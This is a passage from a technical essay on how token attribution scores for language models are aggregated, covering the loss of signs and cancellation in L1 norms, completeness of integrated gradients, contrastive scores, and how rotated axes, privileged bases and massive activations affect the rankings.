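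$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

This is about 0.35 for any $d$ when half the dimensions are unused and half the neurons are active. But Melamed and Caruana expect the average slope along the data to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, so a word's gradient norm could consist mostly of leftover randomness.

To fix this, they discard words whose gradient norm exceeds a threshold. They then train more classifiers on the same kind of data from different random starting values, and rank the remaining words by how similar the gradient directions are across classifiers. Slopes learned from the data should be similar across classifiers, while leftover randomness should differ.

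The paper demonstrates its method on a negative review of a Steven Seagal film and on a malicious script. In the review, the ten words with the largest norms were neutral, while the paper's method picked words from phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". In the script, the norm gave higher scores to the routine network settings at the start, while the paper's method gave higher scores to commands that convert downloaded text into a program and run it.

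Two examples are little evidence, and Melamed and Caruana judge them by whether the chosen words make sense to a person. That measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a classifier may really rely on neutral words. In their own results, LIME and SHAP, which remove or mask parts of the input and observe the output, also picked some of the words with large norms. Melamed and Caruana suspect that both methods share the same bias, but it's also possible that the classifier responded to those words. The proof covers a much simpler network than those that read text, and Melamed and colleagues note that a large gradient alone doesn't guarantee that a small change will alter the label. The argument gives a good reason to distrust large norms, but it doesn't establish how often they are misleading, and it applies to gradient norms in general, not the L1 norm in particular.

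### Sensitivity without realistic edits

The best reply to these objections is that a sensitivity score describes the model near one input, including weaknesses that ordinary text would never reveal, so it need not describe realistic edits. Goodfellow and colleagues defended adversarial training similarly, saying that it uses inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally but expose flaws in the model. Sato and colleagues' results support this view, since shifts that matched no word were almost as useful for training as shifts restricted to the directions of real words. The unrestricted shifts reduced a film-review classifier's error from 7.05% to 6.12%, and the restricted shifts reduced it to 6.08%.

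The reply works for someone looking for weak spots. It doesn't help a reader who wants to know which words led to a classification, because the score for "film" could be high because of shifts that no choice of words would produce. It also gives no reason to prefer a worst-case maximum like the L1 norm to other measures of sensitivity. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), for example, uses an average. It defines a token's sensitivity as the expected change in the model's outputs after a small change to the token, divided by the size of the change to the token.

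The L1 norm is appropriate when there is a reason to limit the change in each entry separately, and rounding is one such reason. If a program stores embeddings in fixed steps, each entry can be off by up to half a step, independently of the others. To first order, the largest error that rounding can cause in the output is then half a step times the L1 norm of the gradient. Floating-point formats instead round each number by up to a fixed percentage of its value, so the corresponding limit is that percentage of the L1 norm of gradient times input. Diao cites rounding and limited storage as reasons for measuring errors entry by entry. Limiting each entry separately describes rounding errors accurately, but few people who look at a heatmap of a film review want to know which word's rounding errors could change the output most.

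## What is lost when signs are dropped

Measuring a token's contribution to an output requires signs at two levels. The signs of the individual entries determine how much the entries cancel when summed, and the sign of the sum shows whether the token supports or opposes the output.

Taking the absolute value of the signed sum loses only the direction of a token's effect. The result shows that "film" has no net effect, but not that "dull" counts against a positive verdict. The L1, L2 and maximum norms lose both the direction and any cancellation between dimensions.

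The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial shows the second loss in a small sentiment classifier. When "exciting" replaced "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film", the prediction changed from negative to positive. The signed scores changed substantially, but the L2 norm of the gradient barely did.

### Scores that add up to the output

Integrated gradients are complete, so their attributions add up to the change in output between the baseline $b$ and the input $x$. The proof follows the straight path from one to the other. At each point on the path, the output changes at a rate equal to each slope times the distance its entry has to cover, added over all entries. Adding up these changes along the whole path gives the total change:

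$$\sum_{i,k} a_{ik} = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha}\, f\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\, d\alpha = f(x) - f(b)$$

Signed entries can be added in any order, so summing each token's entries first doesn't change the total. Combining those token sums into scores for whole words or sentences doesn't change it either.

Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness a sanity check that the attributions account for the model's output reasonably comprehensively. They consider it especially desirable when people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) states the requirement as a match in both sign and magnitude.

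Suppose the attributions for "film", "good" and "dull" are complete, and these are the only words that differ from the baseline. Their signed sums total 1, so the review scores 1 point higher than the baseline, but their L1 norms total 19. If all the entries had the same sizes but were positive, the L1 norms would be the same and the true difference would be 19. If they were all negative, it would be −19. The L1 total therefore only gives an upper limit:

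$$\lvert f(x) - f(b) \rvert \le \sum_i \lVert a_i \rVert_1$$

The sum of the absolute values equals the absolute value of the sum only if no two entries have opposite signs. Dividing the L1 norms by their total makes them add up to 100%, but this doesn't restore completeness. The 53% for "film" is a share of the L1 total, which is 19, while the output changed by only 1. The absolute values of the signed sums total 9, so they don't add up to the change in output either.

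Taking absolute values also breaks linearity, another property that Sundararajan and colleagues ask for. If a model averages the outputs of two others, its attributions should be the averages of theirs. Suppose the second model's attributions for "film" are (−3, 3, −2, 2), the negatives of the first model's. The averaged model's attributions for "film" are then all zero, so their L1 norm is 0, but the average of the two models' L1 norms is 10.

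Two weaker properties still hold when signs are dropped. A token that doesn't affect the output still gets an L1 norm of zero. If only one token differs from the baseline, its L1 norm is at least as large as the change in the output, so it can't be zero if the output changes. L1 norms of complete attributions can therefore show that a token is involved, but they overstate its contribution whenever its entries cancel.

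Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients assign the whole change of 1 to the first input. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could change, assigns one half to each. Both methods satisfy completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that several further axioms are needed to single out integrated gradients, and they note that later papers found counterexamples to the original claims of uniqueness. So completeness is a good reason to keep signs, but it doesn't prove that a token's attribution is the right one.

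Software only approximates the integral, so completeness also serves as a check on the arithmetic. Captum's *IMDB TorchText Interpret*, a tutorial on classifying film reviews, uses 500 steps along the path and computes the "convergence delta", the gap between the attributions' total and the true output difference. It then adds up each token's entries with their signs. A program that stored only L1 norms couldn't run the convergence check later. Before displaying the token scores, the tutorial divides them by the L2 norm of the whole list. For the three example words, this gives 0, 0.78 and −0.62, which keeps the signs and proportions, but the scores no longer add up to 1.

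### Measuring how much cancels

For each token, let $P_i$ be the total of its positive entries and $N_i$ the total size of its negative ones. The L1 norm is $P_i + N_i$ and the signed sum is $P_i - N_i$. Dividing the first by the absolute value of the second measures the cancellation:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert a_i \rVert_1}{\left\lvert \sum_k a_{ik} \right\rvert} = \frac{P_i + N_i}{\lvert P_i - N_i \rvert}$$

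The ratio is 1 if all nonzero entries have the same sign. It is 3 if one total is twice the other, and it grows without limit as the totals approach each other.

| Token | Positive total | Negative total | L1 norm | Signed sum | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Infinite |
| good | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| dull | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 1 |
| All three | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 | 19 |

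If every token had the same ratio, the L1 norm would be a fixed multiple of the absolute signed sum, and both would give the same ranking. The rankings differ only when positive and negative values cancel to different degrees across tokens. In this example, "good" and "dull" stay in the same order, and only "film" moves relative to them.

The ratio takes almost no extra computation, since it uses the same vector as the score. A high value means that the L1 norm is a poor measure of the token's net contribution. The ratio can't be used to tell whether entries with opposite signs are real opposing influences, which depends partly on the axes used to write the embedding.

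### Noise adds up when signs are gone

Cancellation can be useful, because it removes entries that have no consistent direction. Suppose a token's attributions are pure noise, made up of $d$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The average absolute value of such a draw is $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.8s$. With $d = 768$, the embedding size of the base version of BERT, the expected L1 norm is

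$$768 \cdot \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \cdot s \approx 613s$$

The signed sum averages zero, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{768} \cdot s \approx 28s$$

The L1 norm varies little, with a standard deviation of about $17s$, or less than 3% of its average, so a token's noise level almost determines its score. If two tokens contain only noise and one has a standard deviation 10% higher, the noisier one gets the higher L1 norm about 99% of the time. The absolute value of the signed sum ranks it higher only 53% of the time.

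A real contribution affects the L1 norm much less than the signed sum. Suppose one token also contributes $60s$ to the output, spread evenly over its 768 entries. Its signed sum then averages $60s$, more than two standard deviations above zero. Its L1 norm rises by less than $2s$, because the shift moves positive entries away from zero but negative entries toward it. Raising the noise level by just 1% would increase the L1 norm by about $6s$.

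The L2 norm has the same problem. For the same noise it is about $28s$, again with little variation, so it also ranks tokens by noise level. The signed sum is noisy too, so a single large value may be due to chance.

Real attributions are not independent draws from a normal distribution, so these numbers are only a guide. If groups of entries tend to have the same sign, the signed sum varies more than $28s$. But for independent entries with mean zero, the L1 norm generally grows in proportion to $d$ and the typical signed sum only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, so the gap widens in models with larger $d$. Large entries with mixed signs may also reflect real sensitivity, but it is a mistake to read the sum of their absolute values as credit.

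### Why one word and not another

The gradient norm used by Yin and Neubig keeps signs in one step of the calculation and drops them in the next. A language model chooses each word from tens of thousands of candidates, and Yin and Neubig argue that ordinary explanations mix together all the reasons for the choice. For example, GPT-2 predicts "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from". Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, which here is "from". That token explains why the verb ends in "-ing", but not why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying".

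They therefore explain the difference between two scores, $q_t$ for the predicted token (the target) and $q_f$ for the alternative (the foil). The contrastive gradient norm is

$$S_i^{*} = \lVert g_i^{*} \rVert_1, \qquad g_i^{*} = \nabla_{x_i}(q_t - q_f)$$

The subtraction comes before the absolute values, so slopes that are the same for both candidates cancel. For example, "from" gets a low score if it helps "barking" and "crying" equally.

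Yin and Neubig interpret $S_i^{*}$ as how much a token pushes the model to raise the target's probability and lower the foil's. The norm can't measure that, because it gives the same result when the two candidates trade places. Swapping them reverses the sign of the gradient:

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i}(q_f - q_t) \rVert_1 = \lVert -g_i^{*} \rVert_1 = \sum_k \lvert -g_{ik}^{*} \rvert = \lVert g_i^{*} \rVert_1$$

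The heatmap for "why barking and not crying" is identical to the one for "why crying and not barking" under every norm, and also under the absolute value of the signed sum. The signed sum of contrastive gradient times input, which the paper also tests, changes sign when the two candidates are swapped. The paper's L1 score measures how sensitive the gap between the candidates is to each token, regardless of which candidate the token favours.

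They tested the scores on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". For each type of pair, a rule marks the word that decides the matter, in this case "teenagers". One of their measures is the mean reciprocal rank, which awards 1 if the marked word has the highest score, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. These are the averages over the eleven grammatical patterns in their results:

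| Score | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| L1 norm of the gradient | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| The same, contrastive | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input, signed sum | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| The same, contrastive | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Erasing the token | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| The same, contrastive | 0.65 | 0.73 |

Contrast improved every method on average, but the ordinary L1 norm barely beat random numbers on GPT-2 and did no better than them on GPT-Neo. Results also varied widely between grammatical patterns. On GPT-2, contrast raised the L1 norm's result from 0.48 to 0.81 for pronouns that must match a person's gender. When an adjective came between a determiner and its noun, as in "this upset child", the contrastive L1 norm scored only about 0.26, while random numbers scored 0.40.

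The table doesn't isolate the effect of signs, because the L1 norm and the signed sum also use different vectors. The signed sum did better on GPT-2, and the L1 norm did slightly better on GPT-Neo. The rules mark words that Yin and Neubig expected to matter, so the test measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

Ten graduate students in machine learning then guessed which of two words GPT-2 gave a higher probability, for a total of 4,000 answers. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. They were right 63.1% of the time with erasure and 64.6% with contrastive erasure. These gains are small for a task where random guessing would score 50%.

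Yin and Neubig excluded gradient norms from this study because they lack direction and had weaker results on BLiMP. A stronger reason to exclude the contrastive norm is that its heatmap would be the same whichever of the two words the model preferred, so it couldn't help a student choose between them. The contrastive norm still suits tasks where direction doesn't matter. For example, Yin and Neubig also used it when grouping foils that a model distinguishes from the target using similar evidence.

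### When the total is near zero

A signed sum near zero means that a token's positive and negative contributions balance relative to one baseline. The output can still depend on which word is there, even if that word scores the same as a blank. For example, "film" has a signed sum of zero, but replacing it with "flop" has an estimated effect of −4.

A token can also have two large effects that offset each other. In "neither dull nor clever", the word "neither" might raise a sentiment score by reversing "dull" and lower it equally by reversing "clever". Deleting "neither" would then leave the score unchanged. A signed sum could hide the word from a reader looking for words that matter.

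This is the best argument for the L1 norm, but the norm only helps if the two effects appear in different gradient entries. If "neither" affects both adjectives through the same embedding dimensions, the opposing effects cancel within each entry before any aggregation. The entries are then near zero, so their L1 norm is too.

Signs can also be wrong, and a wrong sign can mislead a reader more than a missing one. In the Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial, gradient times input gave only negative scores for one sentence, the opposite of what the other methods found. A signed score includes any errors from the attribution method that produced it, and completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so individual tokens can still have the wrong sign.

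### Keeping more than one number

The simplest remedy is to report $P_i$ and $N_i$ separately. "Film" then has 5 points for and 5 against, while a word with no effect on the prediction has 0 and 0. The signed sum is 0 for both words. The L1 norm distinguishes them, but it gives "film" the same score of 10 as a word with 10 points for and none against. The two totals distinguish all three cases, and a reader can calculate both the signed sum and the L1 norm from them.

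Separating positive from negative token scores gives different totals than separating the individual entries. The signed sums of 0, 5 and −4 give 5 points of support and 4 of opposition, with "film" adding nothing to either. The entries give 10 and 9. A heatmap with one colour for support and another for opposition normally shows the token scores, so it hides the cancellation inside "film".

Another remedy uses different aggregations for different purposes. *XU-RS* (Achara, Sultana et al., 2026) explains a model's uncertainty about its answer to a multiple-choice medical question. Its classifiers can assign probability to a set of answers without dividing it among them. If 0.1 goes to C alone and 0.8 to "B or C", the probability of C lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The paper explains the width of this range, which is 0.8.

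Expected Gradients is a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case other exam questions. Its attributions should add up to the width for the actual question minus the average width for the baselines. Tokens are ranked by the L2 norm of their attributions. To check the calculation, all the signed attributions are summed and the total is compared with the measured difference in width.

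The ranking was tested by setting the top token's embedding to zero and measuring how far the width moved in either direction. On 100 questions per model, zeroing the top token changed the width more than zeroing random tokens did, by 0.038 in SmolLM3-3B and 0.045 in Llama-2-7B. Both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The test ignores the direction of the change, which suits an unsigned score. It didn't compare the L2 norm with the L1 norm or the absolute signed sum, so it doesn't show which is best.

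A stable ranking doesn't guarantee accurate values, because the signed check revealed errors that did not show in the token ranking. In four artificial cases with training questions as baselines, increasing the number of samples left the token order almost unchanged, with a median rank correlation of 0.995. But the attributions missed the width difference by a median of 0.065, more than six times the tolerance of 0.01. With zero vectors as the baseline, the rank correlation was still 0.984, but the median error was 0.64 for a quantity that can only lie between 0 and 1.

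Achara and colleagues warn that the check can miss errors of opposite sign, because these can cancel and leave a small gap. They therefore also compare whole attribution vectors between runs.

A total can also mislead when the baseline changes, as one of their cases shows. Adding a decisive test result to a patient's description reduced the width by 0.479. Comparing the two texts position by position required aligning them, which changed the baseline so much that the difference became an increase of 0.003. The signed attributions correctly added up to 0.003, but this was no longer the difference between the two original texts. The test result accounted for 53% of the L2 norms in that calculation and only 2% when training questions served as baselines. Neither the signed total nor the norms alone could show that the baseline had changed.

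### Methods that preserve the total

Some newer methods produce signed token scores that add up by construction. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits each internal vector of a language model into one part per input token, then passes the parts through the layers separately while keeping the attention weights and neuron activations fixed. The parts' contributions add up exactly to the score of the predicted word. Fixing the attention weights makes this possible, but it leaves out the effect a token has by changing those weights.

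Hong and colleagues gave models questions together with false information, then masked the tokens that contributed most to an internal signal of untruthfulness. Signs matter here because a ranking by absolute value could have masked tokens that reduced that signal. For Llama-2-7B on the CounterFact test, the false information reduced accuracy from 57.5% to 10.2%, and masking with their method, DePass, raised it to 43.1%. An earlier method, which selects tokens by their own internal vectors, reached 25.7%. DePass beat the earlier method for all six models on CounterFact but did worse for two of them on TruthfulQA.

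*DELTATRACE* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for models that write out their reasoning, which also accounts for changes in attention. The method runs the model twice on the same fixed response, once with the original prompt and once with an end-of-text marker in place of each token under study. It then divides the difference between the response's log-probabilities in the two runs, $\Delta F$, among the tokens.

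For each operation in the network, DeltaTrace replaces the slope at one point with the average slope between the two runs. For a function of a single number, this gives the same result as integrated gradients, even where the function has flattened out.

When two quantities multiply and both change, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 2. Their product rises from 0.2 to 1.2, a change of 1. DeltaTrace credits the change in value with 0.4 (the average weight of 0.4 times 1) and the change in weight with 0.6 (the average value of 1.5 times 0.4), which add up to 1. Slopes taken at the original input, where the weight is 0.6 and the value is 2, would give 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4.

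Each operation passes on exactly the change it receives, so the total survives the whole way back to the embeddings. There, DeltaTrace multiplies each entry's average slope $m_{ik}$ by its change $\Delta e_{ik}$ and takes the signed sum:

$$A_i = \sum_k m_{ik}\, \Delta e_{ik}, \qquad \sum_i A_i = \Delta F$$

A positive $A_i$ means that the token supports the response, and the score for a sentence or passage is the sum of its tokens' scores. Entries of opposite sign still cancel within a token, so the method preserves the sign of the token's total but doesn't show how much cancelled.

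Liang and colleagues tested DeltaTrace on 1,243 examples from 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. In one test, they masked the highest-ranked tokens in steps and plotted the response's score. The area under this curve, called RISE, is lower when the score falls faster, so lower is better. Signs matter in this test because masking a token that opposes the response should raise the score. With the model Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the lowest RISE of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks. On mathematical problems, its RISE was 0.232, compared with 0.349 for FlashTrace, the next best.

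FlashTrace did better on all three tasks in which the model had to look up several keys in a long text. With eight keys, it scored 0.352 and DeltaTrace scored 0.429, where lower is better. But DeltaTrace recovered more of the sentences containing the answers on the same tasks. On Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace had a lower RISE than FlashTrace on 9 of the 13 tasks.

Liang and colleagues set negative scores to zero for the recovery test and for a second deletion measure, which compares the falling score with the credit assigned to tokens that are still unmasked. They kept the signs during the calculation and then selected only supporting tokens, whereas an L1 norm would have mixed support and opposition. The results don't isolate the benefit of signs, because DeltaTrace differs from its competitors in many other ways. The deletion tests also replace tokens with the same end-of-text marker that DeltaTrace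 uses as its baseline, which may give it an advantage over methods designed to answer a different question.

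## What is lost when direction is dropped, and why the choice of axes matters

Two tokens can have the same L1 norm but affect the model in opposite or unrelated ways. In the invented sentiment model, the gradient for "film" is (3, 3, 1, −2). Suppose "plot" and "cast" have the gradients below, and all three embeddings shift by (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, −0.1). This shift raises the score most for "film" when no coordinate can change by more than 0.1.

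| Word | Gradient | L1 norm | L2 norm | Maximum norm | Effect of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | (3, 3, 1, −2) | 9 | 4.80 | 3 | +0.9 |
| plot | (−3, −3, −1, 2) | 9 | 4.80 | 3 | −0.9 |
| cast | (3, −3, 2, 1) | 9 | 4.80 | 3 | +0.1 |

Each of the three norms is the same for all three words, although the shift lowers the score for "plot" and barely changes it for "cast". Cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their L2 norms, shows the difference. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones, and is −1 for "film" and "plot" and 0 for "film" and "cast".

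### How turning the axes changes the ranking

The L1 norm also depends on the basis, the set of axes in which a vector's entries are written. The L2 norm does not, as long as the axes stay at right angles and keep their scale. Take the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6) and turn both by 45 degrees, which changes any vector $(a, b)$ into

$$\left(\frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}},\ \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

The results are (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 0.85).

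| Norm | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.6) | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, before | 1 | 1.2 | (0.6, 0.6) |
| L1, after | 1.41 | 0.85 | (1, 0) |
| L2, before and after | 1 | 0.85 | (1, 0) |

The L2 norm stays the same because the squares of the two new entries add up to $a^2 + b^2$. The L1 ranking reverses, although the lengths of the vectors and the angle between them have not changed.

For any vector with $d$ entries, the two norms satisfy

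$$\lVert v \rVert_2 \;\le\; \lVert v \rVert_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\lVert v \rVert_2$$

The L1 norm of a vector is at least its L2 norm, because squaring the L1 norm gives the sum of the squared entries plus cross terms that can't be negative. It is at most $\sqrt{d}$ times the L2 norm, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The two norms are equal when only one entry is nonzero, and the L1 norm reaches its upper limit when all entries have the same absolute value. A rotation can point a vector in any direction without changing its L2 norm, so it can give the L1 norm any value between these limits. With $d = 768$, the largest value is about 28 times the smallest.

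If the axes are chosen at random, the L1 norm of a 768-dimensional vector is about 22 times its L2 norm, with a standard deviation of about 1%, so the two norms rank tokens almost identically. Any larger disagreement between them in a trained model comes from how the vectors lie relative to that model's axes. The L1 norm is therefore more informative than the L2 norm only if those axes are meaningful.

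### The same model in different axes

A transformer can be rewritten in rotated axes without changing its output. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or mirrors vectors without changing their lengths, so that $QQ^{\top} = I$. If a layer multiplies an embedding $x$ by weights $W$, the rotation cancels as long as the weights undo it:

$$(xQ)(Q^{\top}W) = xW$$

In *SliceGPT*, Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove that the token vectors can be rotated throughout a whole transformer without changing its output. They multiply the embedding table by a rotation matrix $Q$, so every token starts as a rotated vector. The first weights of each block undo the rotation, so attention and activation functions work with the same numbers as before. The last weights of the block apply the rotation again, and the result is added to the token's rotated vector. The output layer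 then undoes the rotation.

Between blocks, many models use RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its length. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so rotating before or after this step gives the same result. Other models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of a vector's entries and so depends on the axes. For these models, Ashkboos and colleagues first move the subtraction and the scaling of individual entries into the neighbouring weights, which leaves the model's output unchanged.

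The gradient rotates along with the embedding. Writing the rotated versions as $\tilde{x} = xQ$ and $\tilde{g} = gQ$, we get

$$\lVert \tilde{g} \rVert_2 = \lVert g \rVert_2, \qquad \tilde{x} \cdot \tilde{g} = x Q Q^{\top} g^{\top} = x \cdot g$$

Rotating the embedding axes doesn't change the L2 norm of the gradient or the signed sum of gradient times input. It can change the L1 norm of the gradient. It can also change any norm of gradient times input, because multiplying entry by entry depends on the axes.

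The word "film" shows how large the change can be. Its embedding (1, −1, 2, 1) and gradient (3, 3, 1, −2) have a dot product of zero, so they are at right angles. We can choose new axes with the first along the embedding and the second along the gradient. On these axes, the embedding is (2.65, 0, 0, 0) and the gradient is (0, 4.80, 0, 0), so every product of matching entries is zero.

| Score for "film" | Original axes | New axes |
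|---|---|---|
| L1 norm of the gradient | 9 | 4.80 |
| L2 norm of the gradient | 4.80 | 4.80 |
| Signed sum of gradient times input | 0 | 0 |
| L1 norm of gradient times input | 10 | 0 |
| L2 norm of gradient times input | 5.10 | 0 |

In general, the L1 norm of gradient times input can be anywhere in the range

$$\lvert x \cdot g \rvert \;\le\; \sum_k \lvert x_k g_k \rvert \;\le\; \lVert x \rVert_2\, \lVert g \rVert_2$$

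For any one token, some rotation of the axes gives the lowest possible score and another gives the highest. The score for "film" ranges from 0 to 12.7 and averages 8.1 over random rotations. So a word with no net effect can get a high score just because its embedding and gradient are long. All tokens in a model share the same axes, so one rotation can't usually give every token its lowest score.

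A score that keeps signs can still depend on the axes. The signed sum of the gradient alone is 5 for "film" in the original axes and 4.80 in the new ones. The dot product of the gradient and the embedding is the same in both. The signed sum of integrated gradients also stays the same if the baseline rotates with the embeddings, because it is the dot product of the average gradient and the embedding's difference from the baseline.

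*ABLE* (2026) compares language models by how much each word of a multiple-choice question contributes to the log-probability of each answer. It scores words with the dot product of gradient and embedding because this takes little compute and is easy to analyse mathematically. The dot product also prevents differences between the models' axes from affecting the comparison.

### Should equivalent models get the same explanation?

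Sundararajan and colleagues require attributions to be identical for any two networks that give the same output for every input, however differently the networks are built. They call this implementation invariance. A network may have several sets of weights that compute the same function, and the random starting values can determine which set training reaches. They argue that this shouldn't change the attributions.

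Whether the L1 norm of the gradient meets this requirement depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the embedding vectors, the requirement doesn't apply, because the original and rotated models are different functions: it takes different vectors to get the same output from each. If the input is text, the two models are equivalent, and every token should get the same score in both. Sundararajan and colleagues treat embeddings as the input, but someone reading a heatmap is asking about the text. By that standard, the L1 norm fails for both the gradient and gradient times input.

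A change of units is less of a problem than a rotation. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn characterize integrated gradients using a property called affine scale invariance, which means that attributions stay the same when an input is measured in other units, such as Fahrenheit instead of Celsius. Changing units affects each axis separately, so neither the attribution of each entry nor the L1 norm of these attributions changes. A rotation mixes the axes, so affine scale invariance doesn't cover it.

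### Rotated copies of real models

Engineers already rotate the vectors inside language models to reduce the compute needed to run them. SliceGPT (Ashkboos et al.) rotates them so that the directions with the least variation come last, then deletes those directions. This can remove up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on tasks given without examples. The loss comes from the deletion, because the rotation alone doesn't change the model's output.

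*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami et al., 2024) uses rotation to help with quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. A few very large values make quantization difficult, because the limited set of available steps must cover the whole range. *QuaRot* rotates the model with a randomized Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude, so each large value is spread across many axes. In two dimensions, the basic Hadamard matrix gives the same L1 norms as the 45-degree turn, 1.41 and 0.85. The rotation removed the outliers in a middle layer of LLAMA2-7B. A 4-bit version of the 70B model kept 99% of its performance, and the 6-bit and 8-bit versions had no measurable loss.

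Later methods choose the rotation by training. *DFRot* (2024) describes two, SpinQuant and OSTQuant, which improved results considerably. The same published model can therefore exist in versions that use different axes. A developer who computed L1 norms before and after such a rotation could get different heatmaps from models that behave identically.

### Evidence that trained axes are special

These rotations show that a model can work in any axes, but training might still give the original ones a meaning. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates this for the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads and adds to. In theory its axes should be arbitrary, so a feature would point in a random direction and contribute about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each of the $d$ entries.

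Earlier work found entries up to 20 times larger than any others, always in the same few dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found similar outliers in a model with 200 million parameters, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 dimensions in a typical layer had values above 6. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. Kurtosis was far above 3 in the trained axes but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the trained axes are unusual, or "privileged".

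The models didn't need these axes to perform well, however. Rotating a finished model changed its loss less than retraining it from a different random start did, and models trained with random rotations between their layers performed as well as the original. Elhage and colleagues suspected, but did not claim to have proved, that the axes stood out because of Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models. Adam scales the update of each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of axes.

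Later experiments support the suspicion. The forum post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that a 12-million-parameter model had a privileged basis when trained with Adam, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduces a version of Adam that rotates gradients before computing its running averages. This change almost eliminated the outliers. *S2D* (2026) reviews these findings and concludes that the extreme sizes come mostly from the optimizer, although the directions carry meaning.

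Training with Adam doesn't always produce large outliers. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) describes models trained with Adam whose activations are much smaller because the architecture does the rescaling that outliers otherwise do. So outliers may be useful in one model but unnecessary in another with a different design.

### How a few entries dominate a sum

Some outliers are far larger than those Elhage and colleagues measured. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a value of 2,622 in a hidden layer of LLaMA2-7B, where the median size was 0.2. The largest values appeared only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that such values emerge in one particular layer across models of different sizes and families.

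Suppose one token has the two largest values that Sun and colleagues list, 2,622 and 1,547, and its other 4,094 entries all have the median size. Compared with a token whose entries are all of median size, its L1 norm would be about 6 times as large and its L2 norm about 238 times as large. The two large entries would make up 84% of its L1 norm. The L1 norm is much less sensitive to these outliers than the L2 norm, but only because they lie along the trained axes. In random axes, the ratio of the L1 norms would also be about 238.

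A large entry may carry little information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. When they instead set those activations to their averages over many texts, accuracy didn't change. The model depends on these values, but they are nearly the same for every text.

The baseline matters for any attribution method applied to hidden layers. An almost constant entry can receive a lot of credit with a baseline of zero, but it receives very little with an average baseline because it hardly differs from the average. Taking absolute values can't correct an unsuitable baseline.

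Other outliers affect many more tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 dimensions in LLaMA2-7B that had large values across many tokens and layers, and none of them was among the two dimensions with massive activations. *BERT Busters* (2021) reports that disabling a few outlier dimensions in BERT and similar models significantly disrupted performance, though this changed less than 0.0001% of the parameters. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) defines outlier dimensions partly by the damage that disabling them causes.

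Individual axes in a trained model can also control specific behaviour. The clearest evidence here comes from Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026). *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* reports that a single entry in the input to one layer, at a position fixed for each model, determines whether massive activations appear.

However, most of this evidence concerns hidden layers, while the usual L1 score uses gradients at the input embeddings. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, massive activations first appear after the second layer. Large values in a hidden layer don't show that each entry of an input gradient has a separate meaning.

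In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) find that as massive activations grow during training, the model also becomes more accurate on perturbed input token embeddings. They argue that massive activations keep the model's internal vectors away from points where its behaviour changes abruptly. This connects massive activations to overall sensitivity, but gives no reason to measure that sensitivity along particular axes.

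### Are the +5 and −5 in "film" real?

The positive and negative totals for "film" describe real effects of changing the model's input. To first order, setting the first and third entries of the embedding to zero would lower the score by 5, and setting the other two to zero would raise it by 5. But if the axes were chosen to lie along the embedding and the gradient, setting any single entry to zero would have no first-order effect. Both descriptions are correct for the same model, so the totals alone don't show that "film" contains two opposing influences.

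Better evidence would be a direction that has the same role in many texts. If researchers know such a direction, written as a vector $u$ of length 1, they can calculate the credit that passes through it:

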